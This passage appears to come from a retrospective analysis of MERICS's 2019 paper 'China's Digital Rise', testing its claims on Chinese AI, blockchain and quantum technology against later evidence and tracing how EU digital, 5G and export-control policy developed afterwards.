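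At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. They are some months behind the best American models, which are closed. China has therefore not yet reached its goal for 2030, but it is much closer than one would have expected from its shortage of researchers in 2018. The evidence on talent remains mixed. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter list educational excellence and the large number of science and engineering graduates among China's strengths, but "human capital challenges" and uneven teaching among its weaknesses.

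The warning about chips has held up better. Chinese AI developers still rely on foreign chips, and Beijing is still trying to attract foreign chip companies. Its offers can include full ownership of their Chinese operations, easier access to land, subsidies and tax breaks, according to Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter. Many of these companies still prefer to export to China rather than produce there, partly because they fear theft and partly because of American and European export controls. For some advanced chips and equipment, permission to export depends on who will use them. A foreign government can therefore still slow Chinese companies down by refusing a licence, as ZTE found in 2018.

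The choice between cooperation and self-reliance has also turned out less stark than it looked in 2019, when cooperation meant research centres in Silicon Valley and, increasingly, in Europe. Chinese companies can now share their technology worldwide without a foreign partner by publishing open-weight models, while China is still trying to replace the foreign chips the models run on.

### Blockchain

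China's government wanted to use blockchain but keep central control of a technology designed to work without it. It banned international cryptocurrencies in 2017, and in February 2019 it required blockchain companies to register their users and hand over data on request. Even so, Chinese companies filed 225 of the world's 406 blockchain patents in 2017. Chinese projects raised 25 million dollars on average, more than anywhere else, though the United States had more start-ups and more total funding. The average comes from a chart one person posted on Tableau, a site for sharing data graphics. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg also report that local authorities had set aside 3.57 billion dollars, a district in Guangdong had moved its civil administration onto a blockchain, and the central bank was planning a digital currency. Their most useful observation is that frequent policy changes led companies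 to hold back applications until they knew what the party would allow.

### Quantum technology and the 50 billion dollars

Quantum technology uses the behaviour of very small particles to compute, measure or protect messages. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg write that China had spent at least ten times as much on quantum research as the United States, with estimates starting at 50 billion dollars. MERICS's press text, *China's bold ambitions to lead in digital technologies*, assigns the entire sum to quantum cryptography, which is one branch of the field.

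The case study makes the figure hard to believe. On the same page, "China's Digital Rise" puts central government funding at more than 220 million euros and a fund in Anhui province at nearly 1.6 billion dollars, together less than 2 billion dollars. The military and state-owned defence companies also paid for research from secret budgets, but they would have had to supply most of the missing 48 billion dollars for the figure to be right.

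If the paper's numbering is corrected, the note for the claim appears to lead to a 2016 Medium blog post by the technology commentator Sultan Meghji. In *Has the Battle for Quantum Supremacy Already Been Lost? (2026 Update)*, Meghji (2026) dated the original to 2017 and recalled complaining that China was outspending the United States "50-to-1". That matches neither 50 billion dollars nor ten times as much. The sum may have begun as a ratio, but a recollection ten years later can't prove what the original post said.

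Meghji is not a reliable guide to Chinese budgets. The 2025 update of Meghji's post mentions a Chinese "quantum fund" of 138 billion dollars. *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement*, by the American think tank CSIS, describes the same sum as the planned size of a general state venture fund, with quantum technology as one focus. The total includes money that the state hopes to attract from local governments, banks and private investors.

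Later estimates are much lower. SCSP (2026), an American think tank, puts Chinese government spending at roughly 15 billion dollars by late 2024, compared with about 6 billion by the US government over seven years. Even 15 billion may be too high. The Wire China's *The Quantum Panic* (2025) explains that estimates of 15 to 25 billion probably rely heavily on reports of a 10-billion-dollar laboratory in Hefei, Anhui. The provincial government gave less than 1 billion for the first phase of construction. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, suspect a translation error, since Chinese and English group large numbers differently. Lu Chao-Yang, a physicist at the laboratory, said in 2021 that Google alone might be investing more than the whole of China.

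The paper was more accurate about the technology. It identified encryption as China's strength, and MERICS later judged that China led in quantum communication and the United States in quantum computing. In quantum key distribution, two parties exchange a secret key using light particles, and anyone who intercepts the particles disturbs them, which reveals the interception. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg wondered when China would have a fully operational network. According to CSIS, China's network now runs for more than 12,000 kilometres and reaches 80 cities.

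The value of this lead is disputed. In *The Chinese Industrial Base and Military Deployment of Quantum Technology*, Parker (2024), a physicist at RAND, told a US congressional commission that the National Security Agency considers the method unsuitable for protecting national security systems. He also doubted that it would bring much military advantage. He was just as sceptical about quantum radar, which Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg had named as a project to watch and which the US Defense Department considers impractical.

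The 2019 paper overstated China's independence in quantum technology. It describes China as self-reliant in components such as quantum chips and repeaters, which extend quantum links over long distances. CSIS reports that Chinese teams are still developing repeaters for networks of thousands of kilometres. In 2024 Parker pointed out that the special refrigerators and high-quality lasers came mostly or entirely from European and Japanese companies, and he suspected that China could not yet do without foreign suppliers. China has since come closer to doing so. A co-founder of the company that built the Origin Wukong quantum computer says Chinese suppliers developed 80 percent of its hardware and software. Two Chinese organisations have also announced mass production of the refrigerators. American sanctions on 22 more Chinese quantum organisations in May 2024 gave China another reason to find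 domestic substitutes.

### What patents, papers and funds can show

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg report that China overtook the United States in quantum patents in 2016 and filed twice as many in 2017. *Benchmarking Quantum Technology Performance*, by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, ranks the United States first, followed by Japan and China. Both rankings may be correct, since the result depends on which patents, years and applicants are counted. Patent figures are more useful for showing where a country concentrates its efforts than for ranking countries. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg's breakdown put China first in quantum encryption, second in sensing and fifth in computing, which fits what later studies found about its strengths.

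Article counts have a similar weakness. The paper's chart of AI research shows how many articles each region published, regardless of whether anyone used them. Counting only the most cited articles comes closer to measuring quality, and ECIPE gives China 34 percent of those in quantum communication and the United States 17 percent. Even then, credit is hard to divide between countries because, as Parker notes, American and Chinese quantum scientists work with each other more than with those of any other country.

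Announced funds are the least reliable of the three. In CSIS's *Quick Take*, a discussion of quantum competition, Shivakumar warned that a government target might lead people to relabel other work as quantum research. Comparisons of state funding also leave out private money, which matters more in the United States. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Quantum?* (2024) cites RAND's finding that Chinese quantum start-ups had $44 million in capital, compared with $1.28 billion for American ones.

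Outsiders can sometimes test the technology directly. Brian Siegelwax, who has tried more than a hundred quantum platforms and tools, told The Wire China that Origin Wukong made more errors than other systems. He found one user in the queue, although the company was reporting millions of visits. Chinese open-weight AI models are even easier to check, because anyone can download one and compare it with American models.

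## What the paper advised and what the EU did

### Four futures

The last chapter of *China's Digital Rise* starts from two uncertainties: whether Beijing would pursue its digital ambitions cooperatively or assertively, and whether Europe would respond together or stay divided. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg combine them into four scenarios:

| | China cooperative | China assertive |
|---|---|---|
| **Europe united** | "Safeguarding interests" (best case): Europe limits its risks and secures fair conditions | "Competitive": European policy drives confrontation with China |
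| **Europe divided** | "No political response": Chinese IT companies keep expanding in Europe | "China races ahead" (worst case): China and the United States leave Europe behind |

In the paper's best case, Beijing ends its massive support for the big IT companies and protects data and intellectual property better. The authors thought this more likely while Chinese companies still needed foreign components and partners. In this scenario, EU countries also align their digital rules, strengthen their trade defences and build a more competitive industry. Chinese skill with platforms could then complement Europe's lead in smart manufacturing.

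Without a political response, Chinese companies keep acquiring payment licences and smart city contracts faster than legislators can react. European companies help them because cooperation gives them access to a large market with looser rules on customer data. China counts as "cooperative" here even though its government keeps supporting its companies, so the label seems to mean little more than that there is no open conflict.

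In the competitive scenario, the EU protects its critical infrastructure, and Beijing responds by increasing subsidies, pushing harder for self-reliance and probably stepping up cyber-espionage. Chinese companies also lure specialists away with high pay and fast promotion. Europe's strict data protection might at least become a selling point. In the worst case, China solves its economic problems while EU countries follow national and protectionist policies. Europe's digital systems then may not work together, and its energy and traffic networks depend on foreign suppliers.

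The authors present the two conditions as independent in the grid, but they link them in their account of the competitive scenario, where European toughness makes China more assertive. If Europe unites in the hope of reaching the best case, it may therefore end up in the competitive one. The authors also allow for several scenarios occurring at once, which is realistic but makes the forecast very hard to disprove.

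### The 16 recommendations

Eight of the paper's recommendations are about strengthening Europe, four about dealing with China and four about working with other countries. None has a deadline or a budget, and few name the office that should act.

The most urgent recommendation concerned 5G. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg wanted EU countries to assess the risks together, as the Commission had just asked them to do, and to depend less on outside suppliers in all critical infrastructure. They also wanted governments to tell each other what Chinese technology companies were doing in such infrastructure, which they could do through the Commission's digital department, the EU's intelligence analysis centre or its cyber security agency, ENISA. A country that discovered a problem could then warn the others before they signed a contract.

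"China's Digital Rise" also suggested attaching conditions to Chinese investors' access to the EU's digital market. Europe was already open to companies such as Alibaba, so its negotiators had little to offer in return for better access to China's market. Conditions would give them something to trade. The paper only asked the EU to "consider ways" of doing this and did not explain which conditions would be compatible with the EU's trade commitments.

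The paper also advised the EU to tighten export controls to stop European companies from helping to build surveillance systems in China or in countries that buy Chinese ones. Because of China's civil-military integration, it recommended that the EU monitor joint research for military uses. It advised European institutes to set "red lines" and exit options before starting a project with Chinese partners, and to insist on equal access to the data and equal rights to publish.

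"China's Digital Rise" advised the EU to systematically track China's weaknesses and dependencies and use them to press for better terms. The advice is clever, but following it could undermine the best case, which depends on China still needing foreign technology. Each time a foreign government exploits that need, Beijing has another reason to end it.

The paper proposed a "Europe-China Economic Strategy and Digital Futures Task Force" to coordinate policy between Commission departments and member states. The task force would also commission short research projects and join semi-official talks with allies and with China. Think tanks like MERICS would be obvious candidates to do the research, but the authors do not mention this interest.

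The paper's other recommendations are more general. Europe should finance its digital industry better and harmonise its rules. It should object publicly when Chinese cyber rules infringe Europeans' privacy, but cooperate with China selectively on matters such as industrial AI. It should also give digital issues priority in talks on world trade and on an EU-China investment agreement. Elsewhere, it should promote its data protection law, work on how international law applies to states in cyberspace, and offer its own "Connectivity Strategy" as an alternative to the Digital Silk Road, China's umbrella term for its digital projects abroad.

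Finally, "China's Digital Rise" called for closer alignment with the United States and its partners in the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance, as well as with Japan and South Korea. The authors knew that this is hard to combine with strategic autonomy. They told Europe to prepare for more American pressure over its digital ties with China and complained that Donald Trump's "America first" policy hampered cooperation. But they argued that Europe and the United States, as democracies, had more interests in common with each other than either had with China.

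That is a good reason for the two to work together where they agree, but it is less help to a government facing an American demand it would rather refuse. The Netherlands was in this position when Washington pressed it to restrict exports of chip-making machines by the Dutch company ASML. The Dutch government extended its export controls in 2023. DGAP (2023), a German foreign policy think tank, described American pressure on the EU over China as a pressing issue for policymakers.

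### Who used the paper

The European Political Strategy Centre ordered the earlier foresight paper, which is direct evidence that people inside the Commission wanted this kind of analysis. The only confirmed trace after publication is one entry in a library bulletin.

The Council of the EU's *Think Tank Review* (2019) listed the paper in its May issue as one of six works on China. The Council's library, which compiles the review, is open to staff of the EU institutions and of the member states' representations in Brussels. The entry consists of four sentences taken almost word for word from the paper. They include the warning that Europe could be trapped between China and the United States, but none of the more specific recommendations. A disclaimer states that the listed works do not represent the Council's views. Officials could easily have found the paper this way, but the entry does not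 show that they read it or acted on it.

The same library also prepared a reading list for the EU-China summit of 9 April 2019. The list, the Council of the EU's *EU-China Summit* (2019), includes three other MERICS publications but not *China's Digital Rise*. One of the three is by Meia Nouwens and Helena Legarda, who also drafted parts of *China's Digital Rise*. Timing may explain the omission, because the summit took place within days of the paper's release.

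*Digital sovereignty for Europe* (Madiega, 2020), a European Parliament briefing from July 2020, does not cite the MERICS paper, although it covers Chinese 5G equipment, AI, quantum patents and strategic autonomy. Its definition of digital sovereignty refers to *Rethinking Strategic Autonomy in the Digital Age*, a note that the European Political Strategy Centre published in July 2019. The think tank's earlier commission does not make this reference an indirect citation of the MERICS paper.

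Madiega also proposes that the EU consider a task force, an idea the briefing credits to Mark Leonard and Jeremy Shapiro of the European Council on Foreign Relations rather than to MERICS. Unlike the task force in the MERICS paper, theirs would identify strategic industries in which the EU might limit foreign investment or relax its rules on state aid and competition.

### What the EU did after 2019

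Many later EU measures resemble the authors' advice, but several were under way before April 2019.

On 5G, member states assessed their risks, as the Commission had recommended in March 2019, and warned against relying too heavily on one supplier. In January 2020 they agreed with the Commission on a "toolbox" of security measures. These included keeping high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of networks and encouraging operators to use more than one supplier. The authors had taken the Commission's 2019 recommendation as their model, so in this case the paper followed EU policy.

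The toolbox was not binding. Poutala, Sinkkonen and Mattlin (2022) observe in *EU Strategic Autonomy and the Perceived Challenge of China* that member states with different economic and security interests still had to do much of the work of carrying out EU goals. Rühlig (2025) describes in *The "Huawei Saga" in Europe Revisited* how widely the results differed. Germany, Europe's largest telecoms market, reached only a tentative agreement in July 2024. Its operators promised to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their core 5G networks by the end of 2026 and to replace critical management software elsewhere in the networks by the end of 2029.

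The two companies' position in Europe shrank by only 5 to 10 percent after the toolbox, according to Wang (2026), in *European Strategic Formulation on Tech Security vis-à-vis China*. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg had urged governments to agree on a position to prevent a "digital split across Europe", but the split happened anyway. In January 2026 the Commission tried to end the split by proposing a revised Cybersecurity Act with binding rules. Mobile operators would have three years to remove high-risk suppliers' key components once the EU had published a list of those suppliers. Parliament and the member states still had to approve the proposal.

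The EU tightened its export controls in 2021 with a new regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Exporters must now alert the authorities if they know a buyer may use surveillance technology for repression or serious human rights abuses, even when the product is not on a control list. The authorities can then require a licence. The regulation closes part of the gap "China's Digital Rise" identified, but its effect still depends largely on what exporters find out about their customers and how strictly each country enforces the rules. The Commission had proposed the reform in 2016, before MERICS published its advice.

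The EU measure closest to the paper's advice on joint research is a non-binding Council recommendation of May 2024. It encourages governments, funders and universities to check the security risks of international projects, whatever country the partners come from.

Two other laws come close to conditional market access, though neither is limited to China or to digital companies. One is the foreign subsidies regulation, which since 2023 has allowed the Commission to investigate companies that use money from non-EU governments to buy European firms or win public contracts. A Chinese state-owned train maker withdrew from a Bulgarian tender in 2024 after the Commission opened an investigation.

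The International Procurement Instrument, in force since 2022, is closer to reciprocity as the paper describes it. It lets the EU restrict bidders from countries that keep European companies out of their own public contracts. The Commission first used it in June 2025, when it excluded Chinese companies from large public contracts for medical devices. The Commission had first proposed the instrument in 2012, and Madiega was still calling for its completion in 2020.

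The EU and China concluded negotiations on the investment agreement in principle in December 2020, with a promise that European investors could own up to half of a cloud business in China. In May 2021 the European Parliament froze its work on the agreement because China had sanctioned several of its members, and the agreement has been stalled since.

"China's Digital Rise" called for new sources of finance, and the Commission's proposed budget for 2028 to 2034 includes one. According to ECDPM, a Dutch-based think tank on development policy, a new European Competitiveness Fund would set aside 48.5 billion euros for the digital sector. The proposal also has an article on "secure connectivity" at home and abroad.

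The EU has also become much more active in other countries. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the Union's foreign policy research agency, examined 199 EU-led digital initiatives around the world and found that they now went well beyond regulation and included infrastructure, research and cyber security. But its *Autonomy through partnerships* (2026) concludes that so many separate programmes have weakened strategic oversight and made the EU's position harder to discern. The EU still lacks the coordination that the 2019 task force was supposed to provide.

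Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau of MERICS expects the next test to come from NearLink, a Chinese short-range wireless technology that competes with Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. In *From 5G to NearLink*, he warns of another "Huawei moment" for Europe but believes Brussels has the tools to avoid it if it acts quickly.

### Did a tougher Europe provoke China?

Some events since 2019 fit the competitive scenario closely. In March 2021, China responded to the EU's sanctions over Xinjiang the same day with a longer sanctions list of its own. In July 2025, about two weeks after the EU excluded Chinese companies from large medical device contracts, China imposed similar limits on European companies.

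On 5G, however, European restraint did not preserve access to the Chinese market. Nokia and Ericsson have lost two-thirds of their market share in China since 2020, according to Wang, even though Europe moved slowly against Huawei and ZTE. China also began its drive for self-reliance, with plans such as Made in China 2025, years before the EU hardened its policy.

European toughness therefore explains particular acts of retaliation better than it explains the general direction of Chinese policy. Nobody can know whether Beijing would have gone further had the EU been stricter on 5G. But part of Ericsson's loss followed Sweden's decision in October 2020 to ban Huawei from its 5G networks, which suggests that a country acting alone is easy to retaliate against. This supports the paper's argument for unity, even if unity does not prevent retaliation.

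### Digital sovereignty and the United States

Ursula von der Leyen, who became president of the Commission in December 2019, promised that Europe would achieve "technological sovereignty" in critical areas. Politicians soon used this term and "digital sovereignty" for much of what Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg had called strategic autonomy.

Critics feared that "digital sovereignty" was a new name for protectionism. In the subtitle of *The European Union and the Search for Digital Sovereignty* (2020), the Atlantic Council asked whether Europe was "Building Fortress Europe", and in the paper it complained that hardly anyone had defined the term clearly. In *Europe's Quest for Technology Sovereignty*, Bauer and Erixon (2020) also found the term ambiguous. They wanted Europe to stay open to foreign technology and to set global standards with the United States. If governments favour European suppliers,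 other businesses may have to pay more or use worse products, which would make Europe less competitive.

ECIPE, which published the study, acknowledges support from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include large American technology companies. Those companies would lose business if Europe preferred its own suppliers, though that doesn't make the study's argument wrong.

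Defenders reply that autonomy does not mean isolation, a point Arco Escriche (2022) makes in *How can the European Union achieve digital strategic autonomy?*. Madiega likewise includes cooperation with non-EU companies in the definition of digital sovereignty. The briefing gives the example of Barcelona, which put "data sovereignty" clauses in its public contracts. Companies that collect data while providing a city service must return them to the city in machine-readable form. This condition applies equally to German, American and Chinese companies. Limits on foreign takeovers, however, treat companies according to where they come from, so the charge of protectionism is fair only for some measures.

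The EU has not settled how far to go. DGAP found that EU bodies and governments were using "open strategic autonomy" to try to solve different problems, and so wanted different tools. Some hoped to bring production back to Europe, while others wanted a wider range of foreign suppliers.

Much of the European debate was about American companies from the start. The Atlantic Council reports that Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, equated letting American cloud companies store European data abroad with losing sovereignty. Madiega cites an estimate that 92 percent of the data produced in the Western world was stored in the United States and 4 percent in Europe. In 2018 Amazon had 47.8 percent of the world market for rented cloud infrastructure and Microsoft 15.5 percent, compared with 7.7 percent for Alibaba. European governments also worried about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that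 lets US authorities demand data that American companies store abroad.

The pandemic gave them another example in 2020, when Apple and Google's technical choices made it harder for France and some other countries to build the contact-tracing apps they wanted. That summer, Hobbs warned in *Europe's digital sovereignty* that Europe could become a battleground between the United States and China and could no longer rely on its power to make rules. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg had hoped that its data protection law would help the EU lead the world in digital ethics. The law has influenced legislation in many countries, but it could not create a European cloud industry.

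Europeans became much more worried about the United States in Trump's second term. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account after Washington imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. European officials saw from the case that an American political decision could affect them through software they used every day.

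In June 2025 the EU published an International Digital Strategy. EUISS argues that the strategy's emphasis on cooperation is a reminder that autonomy is different from autarky, and that a wider choice of partners would reduce Europe's dependence on the United States. That November, France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, and the Commission's work programme for 2026 included a law to expand European cloud and AI capacity. *Navigating Dependencies, Power, and Democratic Resilience in a Changing Global Order* (Fratini, Pohle and colleagues, 2026), a brief for the Commission's research service, recommends reducing dependence in critical infrastructure "where feasible and strategic" and using economic policy to make coercion less likely.

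Such advice applies to American cloud services as much as to Chinese network equipment. In 2019 Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg also warned that American suppliers might dominate a divided Europe, but they put the United States first among the countries Europe should try to align with more closely.
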